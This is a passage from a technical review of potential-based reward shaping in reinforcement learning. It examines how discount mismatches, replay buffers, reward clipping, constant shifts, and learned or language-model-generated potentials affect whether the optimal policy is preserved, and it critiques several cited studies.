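In an endless task, the problem remains even as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The bonus per step gets smaller, but later steps are discounted less. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ always add up to 1, so the leftover is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits. If the shaping factor is lower than the learner's, the leftover is negative and the agent has a reason to avoid promising states.

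The correct formula can reward an agent for standing still, which can look like a mistake and may tempt designers to drop the discount factor. In the lava grid, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps that adds up to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 from the same source in a successful 20-step episode. These rewards are needed to make the discounted totals equal.

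*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards generated by language models and notes that they have no invariance guarantee because they don't enforce the discount correction.

### A factory with mismatched factors

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. The potential rose when agents finished tasks and fell with every step and every collision or other breach of the factory's rules. The shaping reward used a discount factor of 1, while the learners used 0.95 in three of the four scenarios. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal factors, but judge the practical impact of the mismatch "negligible (at least in our case)".

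Ritz and colleagues base this on the fourth scenario, where both discount factors were 1 and the agents moved to an absorbing state with zero potential at the end. When the program phased in some of the penalties during training, the agents did their work and committed few violations. However, this scenario had six agents and an emergency signal that required them to freeze, while the others had four or eight agents and no such signal. Ritz and colleagues report no comparison in which only the discount factor changes, so their results can't show how much the mismatch matters.

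The design makes the comparison harder still, because the agents had no separate task reward. The changes in potential were their whole reward. An episode starts with a potential of 0, so if the final potential stays in place, the return in the mismatched scenarios is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\Phi(s_{k+1})$$

This is the boundary term plus the leftover from the mismatch. If the program had followed both conventions, every policy would have had a return of zero, so the agents' entire incentive came from the two departures from the theory.

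If the program matched the description, the same calculation shows that every policy in the fourth scenario had the same return. The agents may have learned useful behaviour only because their networks didn't link the final deduction to earlier actions. The study shows that changes in potential can train agents to follow a specification, but it isn't evidence that a mismatch is harmless in a task with its own reward.

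Deep Q-learning has no guarantee of finding the best policy, as Ritz and colleagues also argue, but that doesn't justify shaping the reward in a way that changes which policy is best.

### Tasks without discounting

With $\gamma = 1$, discounting doesn't shrink the boundary term. Klassen's University of Toronto slides therefore add two conditions for undiscounted tasks. The task must have an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and which gives no further reward, and every policy must reach it with probability 1. If that state has potential 0, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, as before. Without these conditions, an agent could move back and forth forever between states with potentials 0 and 10, and its running total of shaping reward would never converge.

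Grześ reaches the same condition by counting how often the agent is expected to enter and leave each state. For every state except the start and the exits, the two counts are equal, so its potential cancels. This leaves the starting potential and the sum, over all exits, of each exit's potential times the probability of ending there. If all exits have the same potential $C$, the sum adds $C$ to every policy's return, because the probabilities add up to 1. Giving all exits the same potential is therefore harmless without discounting, unlike in the discounted case above.

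In some endless tasks, the agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. With a shaping factor of 1, the average shaping reward over $T$ steps is $(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0))/T$. This goes to zero as $T$ grows if the potential is bounded, so shaping leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. If the program still uses a factor of 0.95 from a discounted version of the task, an agent that stays at potential 10 receives a shaping reward of $-0.5$ per step, which drives it away from the high-potential states that were meant to attract it.

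## Do the guarantees survive neural networks, replay and learned potentials?

The shaping theorems compare the best policies of two decision problems. They don't predict which policy a neural network will have when training stops. Two potentials that both leave the best policy unchanged can lead the same network to very different results.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping with PPO in 160 training runs on small grid mazes, using tests they had registered in advance. The agent saw only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area around it. In the grid with a line of lava, a potential that measured the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning at both view sizes. The area under its learning curve was 0.27 to 0.39 higher than with no shaping or with a straight-line potential, which ignores obstacles. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference.

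A plain bonus for progress, with no deduction for moving back, did much worse, and none of the 20 runs that used it learned the task. But the potential form didn't ensure success. In a grid with an ordinary wall instead of lava, some runs with the shortest-path potential and the 5 by 5 view got stuck in loops and never learned.

PPO judges actions by comparing rewards with a critic's estimates. Suppose the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, so that its estimate for each state is $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The one-step error is then

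$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big[V(s')-\Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s)-\Phi(s)\big] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The potential cancels, so shaping affects the policy only while the critic is inaccurate. In these mazes the critic can't become fully accurate, because the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map and the critic receives only the local view. A potential that depends on hidden information can bias one-step estimates permanently. PPO combines estimates over many steps, which should reduce the bias but not remove it. The remaining bias might explain the loops, but the experiments don't test this.

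### Reusing old transitions

Many deep learning agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. They often also keep a target network, a copy of the value network that lags behind the original, and use it to estimate the value of the next state. The lag keeps the learning targets steadier.

If the potential changes during training, the program needs a rule for which shaping reward to use with a stored transition. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent moved from a state $s$ with potential 2 to a state $s'$ with potential 5. The designer has since revised these potentials to 6 and 9.

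| What the program does | Shaping reward for the stored transition |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the original reward | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Updates only the arrival term | 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1 |
| Recomputes both terms | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 |

Bahrpeyma distinguishes the last two options, which are easy to confuse. Updating only the arrival term breaks the cancellation because the stored transition that leaves $s'$ still subtracts the old potential of 5. Passing through $s'$ therefore gains the agent $0.9\times(9-5)=3.6$. More training on the same data doesn't remove this surplus, which acts as a bonus for visiting states whose potential has risen.

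Recomputing both terms gives ordinary static shaping under the current potential, so the 1999 theorem, not the 2012 one, guarantees that the best policy stays the same after every revision. But the learned values go out of date. If a revision raises the potential of $s'$ from 5 to 9, a network that has learned $V(s')-5$ has to learn $V(s')-9$, and the target changes again with the next revision. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of static problems.

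The target network prolongs the adjustment. Until it catches up, its value for $s'$ is too high by 4, so the learning target for entering $s'$ is too high by 3.6. The same error occurs when the program updates only the arrival term, but here it is temporary.

Keeping the original rewards follows the timing rule along the trajectory the agent took. But a random sample from the buffer can combine one action's reward from a period of high potential with another's from a period of low potential. This can make the worse action look better, as out-of-date entries in a Q-table can. Recomputing both terms restores the correct ranking of the actions.

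That favours recomputing, but Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the options and doesn't recommend any of them. One compromise is to revise the potential rarely and empty the buffer each time, which wastes data. Another is to limit how fast the potential can change. Learners that sum rewards over several steps need extra care, because mixing versions of the potential within one sum can break the cancellation again.

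PPO trains only on fresh data, so it avoids the storage problem. Its critic's target still keeps changing if the potential does.

### Clipping and normalisation

Deep learning programs often modify rewards before training on them, and this can destroy the potential form even when the designer's formula is correct.

Clipping limits each reward to a fixed range. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent climbs from potential 0 to 1 to 2 and then drops back to 0 in one move. The shaping rewards are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero. Clipping them to between −1 and 1 changes the −2 to −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes round the loop.

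The program can avoid this by clipping the task reward before adding the shaping reward. The guarantee then applies to the clipped task. If one target in a game gives 10 points and another gives 100, clipping makes them equally valuable, and shaping preserves the best policy for that simplified game.

Normalisation divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. A fixed divisor doesn't change the best policy, because it scales all rewards by the same positive number. With a changing divisor, the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly. If an agent enters a state with potential 10 when the divisor is 2 and leaves when it is 2.5, it gains 5 and loses only 4, ignoring discounting. The effect should fade as the divisor settles, but shaping matters most early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar normalise rewards in their program and note that this makes the cancellation in the critic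 only approximate.

Some programs also subtract the average reward on every step, which carries the same risk as a constant bonus in tasks that end.

Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring, and possibly normalising, the task and shaping rewards separately. If the shaping reward has its own changing divisor, the program should divide the potential when the agent enters a state, store the result, and subtract that stored value when the agent leaves.

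### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant $c$ to every non-terminal potential changes each shaping reward before the last step by

$$\gamma c - c = -(1-\gamma)c$$

The reward for the last step changes by $-c$, because the terminal potential stays at zero. Over a whole episode these changes add up to $-c$, however long the episode is, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant can still determine whether an agent learns anything in the available time.

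In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko explain this by looking at the first update. Suppose all Q-values start at the same number $Q_0$. After the agent tries an action, its entry rises if the shaped reward is above $(1-\gamma)Q_0$ and falls if it is below. Shaping guides exploration well if entries rise for steps to higher potentials and fall for other steps. If the task gives the same reward $r$ on every ordinary step, the designer can correct for both $r$ and $Q_0$ by changing every reward by

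$$b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$$

This corresponds to adding $-b/(1-\gamma)$ to the potential.

The problem also occurs without neural networks. On a 25 by 25 grid, a tabular agent received the ideal potential, $V^*$, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when its Q-values started at −1 or 1. Another grid test gave a reward only at the goal and used starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching $b$ led to the best route within 250,000 steps. A designer can choose better starting values for a table, but a network's are harder to control, and its values can change even for states the agent has never visited.

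As a side effect, the correction can add a large bonus to the last step of an episode. When each step in the grid had a reward of −1 and the Q-values started at zero, the rule gave $b=1$. With $\gamma=0.95$, this lowered the potential by 20 and added about 20 to the reward for the last step of any episode. The program also set the potential to zero when an episode reached its 250-step limit, so the agent got the same bonus for running out of time as for reaching the goal. Some runs converged very quickly, while in others the agent kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out.

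Müller and Kudenko then tested deep Q-learning on cart pole and mountain car, with $\gamma=0.99$ and ten runs per setting. They corrected only for the step reward, not for the networks' starting values, which mostly lay between −1 and 1.

| | Cart pole | Mountain car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward per step | 1 | −1 |
| Potential is highest when | The pole is upright | The car is moving fast |
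| $b$ that cancels the step reward | −1 | 1 |
| Effect of that $b$ on the last step | −100 | +100 |
| Result | Faster than no shaping with $b$ at or below 0; almost no success above 0 | Reliable only with $b=0$ or $b=1$; best with 1 |

The effect on the last step may explain much of this pattern. A positive $b$ adds a large reward to that step. This rewards failure in cart pole, where episodes usually end when the agent drops the pole, and success in mountain car, where they end when the car reaches the top. Rewards on earlier steps cancel the added reward over a full episode, but a network can act on the large final reward long before it has learned the earlier ones.

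Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials, so an agent that stood still received a small positive reward at every step. To investigate why their agents looped, they shifted the potential up by 1. This removed the reward, but the loops remained, so they concluded that the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

However, the shift also changed the reward for reaching the goal. The goal was 12 moves from the start, so the last step into it now had a shaping reward of $-11/12$, or about −0.92. An agent that reached the goal after 100 actions earned a task reward of 0.72, so its total reward for that step was negative. The shifted runs may have failed because of this negative reward, which makes the test weaker evidence than it seems.

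### When progress earns a negative reward

No constant can give every small step the right sign. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and an agent moves from a potential of 100 to 100.5. The shaping reward is

$$0.99\times100.5 - 100 = -0.505$$

so the agent loses reward for making progress. The ranking of moves is still correct, because standing still earns −1 and moving back to 99.5 earns −1.495. But an agent whose Q-values start at zero sees the value of the good action fall below those of the actions it hasn't tried, and switches to one of them.

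For positive potentials, this happens whenever the potential rises by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. That threshold is about 1.01 at a potential of 100 and about 0.1 at a potential of 10. Müller and Kudenko's own inequality therefore implies that the problem is more likely where potentials are large, although they write the opposite. With negative potentials, the agent can instead gain reward for moving away from the goal. For example, a fall from −100 to −100.5 earns +0.505.

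Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't help, because the threshold grows by the same factor. Subtracting 100 from every potential would fix the step from 100 to 100.5, but a state at 50 would then have potential −50, where small steps backwards earn a positive reward. This problem matters most in tasks such as robot control, where each time step brings little progress. Shorter time steps make it worse unless the designer also raises $\gamma$.

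Müller and Kudenko's partial remedy is a potential that grows exponentially. If the original potential lies between 0 and 1, they use $32^{\Phi(s)}$ instead. The shaping reward becomes

$$32^{\Phi(s)}\big(\gamma\,32^{\delta} - 1\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the rise in the original potential. Its sign no longer depends on the current potential. With $\gamma=0.99$, any rise above about 0.003 earns a positive reward. Smaller rises still don't, so the designer has to know how much progress a typical step makes.

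### The agent's own value estimates as the potential

Since $V^*$ is the ideal potential, an obvious approach is to use the agent's current estimate of it. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to

$$\Phi(s) = \eta\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that controls the strength of the shaping. The potential changes whenever the network does, but each update uses the same version for both states. This is static shaping under the current estimate, so the arrival and departure terms don't come from different versions.

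That alone doesn't show that learning will settle, because the agent's rewards now depend on its own estimates. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore proved a separate convergence theorem for tables. If $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, repeatedly updating the whole table leads to

$$Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}V^*(s)$$

The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so greedy choice is optimal.

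With $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's upper limit for $\eta$ is about 0.005. The best value in the Atari experiments was about 2, roughly 400 times larger, so the theorem doesn't cover the successful runs.

A simple example suggests why such a large value can still work. Suppose a state has one action, which ends the episode with a reward of 9, and $\eta=2$. The learning target is $9-2Q$. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, estimates starting from 0 diverge: 9, −9, 27, −45 and so on. If each update moves the estimate only 10% of the way to the target, it settles at 3, the value given by the formula. The proof assumes complete replacement, while neural networks learn in small steps. The example makes stability at larger $\eta$ plausible for networks but doesn't prove it.

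Adamczyk and colleagues tested deep Q-learning on 40 Atari games. They tried seven values of $\eta$, including zero, with five runs of 10 million steps for each. With $\eta$ near 2 in every game, the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. When they chose the best non-zero $\eta$ for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six.

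The game-by-game comparison is biased towards shaping, because it compares the best of six shaped settings with a single unshaped one. With only five runs per setting, some of the gains could be luck. The same selection makes the six failures more convincing, since even the best shaped setting did worse than no shaping in those games. The aggregate result is fairer, although the choice of 2 also came from looking at the scores.

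The gains may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simple learner that estimates state values, the method is the same as unshaped learning with the learning rate multiplied by $1+\eta$ and the rewards divided by $1+\eta$. With $\eta=2$, the learning rate is tripled and the rewards are cut to a third. The match isn't exact for deep Q-learning, but all the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate. Testing unshaped agents at higher learning rates would help to separate the two explanations.

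The Atari programs also clipped every task reward to −1, 0 or 1. They added the shaping later, when computing the learning targets, so clipping did not change its potential-based form. However, any guarantee applies to the game with clipped rewards, not the original score.

### Potentials from vision-language models

A potential can also come from a model trained on other data. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision-language model pairs of images from the agent's experience, along with a short description of the goal. The model picks the image that is closer to the goal. A second network learns scores that agree with these choices, and the scores serve as the potential.

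The program requests 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps, retrains the scoring network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 theorem here, but Bahrpeyma leaves their claim unverified because the description doesn't make clear whether the program recomputes one term or both. The algorithm recomputes "shaping rewards" with the updated network, which most naturally means it applies the whole formula again. If so, the best policies stay the same after each revision, but this follows from the 1999 theorem rather than the 2012 one. Neither theorem shows that the agent will converge while the revisions continue, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes in the reward may hinder convergence.

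The method was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The model's choices were also checked against the true distances to the goal. Always picking the same image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct choices | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Faster |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Faster |
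| Press a button | 59% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-designed reward |
| Open a window | 55% | Faster |
| Open a door | 49% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Slightly better |

The model used for the last four tasks chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of the images' order. A competing method that used the same kind of labels added the learned scores directly to the task reward, which interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. This supports using unreliable scores as potentials instead of bonuses.

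The gain over the task reward alone is harder to interpret. In another test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that answered correctly a chosen share of the time, and ran each setting 20 times. When every answer was wrong, the agents did worse at first but still ended up ahead of unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading shaping improved exploration. Some of the benefit in the main tests may therefore not have come from the model's knowledge. The unshaped agents also had a replay buffer five times as large, so shaping wasn't the only difference between the groups.

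### Scores for a changing subgoal

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to split a task into subgoals and to score the agent's progress on the current one. They claim that shaping with these scores preserves the best policies however wrong the scores are. For a subgoal $g$, the shaping reward is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$$

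The shaping terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent picks up a key. The resulting state scores 1 for the subgoal "pick up the key" but only 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The shaping reward adds $0.9\times1$ when the agent enters this state and subtracts only 0.2 when it leaves one step later, so after discounting the agent gains an extra $0.9\times(1-0.2)=0.72$. A route that completes more subgoals can collect more of these bonuses, even if the task doesn't require those subgoals.

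The remedy is to use the new subgoal in the arrival term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g')$. The paper's proof requires this version because it treats each pair of state and subgoal as a single state, but the paper's formula and algorithm both use the old subgoal.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically on a task with three states, but it had no subgoals to switch between, so the check couldn't reveal the error. They also left a non-zero potential at the end of the episode. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best value should fall from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71. The difference is the boundary term, $0.9^2\times1=0.81$. The best policy stayed the same in this task, which has only one exit. They leave testing whether the method speeds up learning to later experiments.
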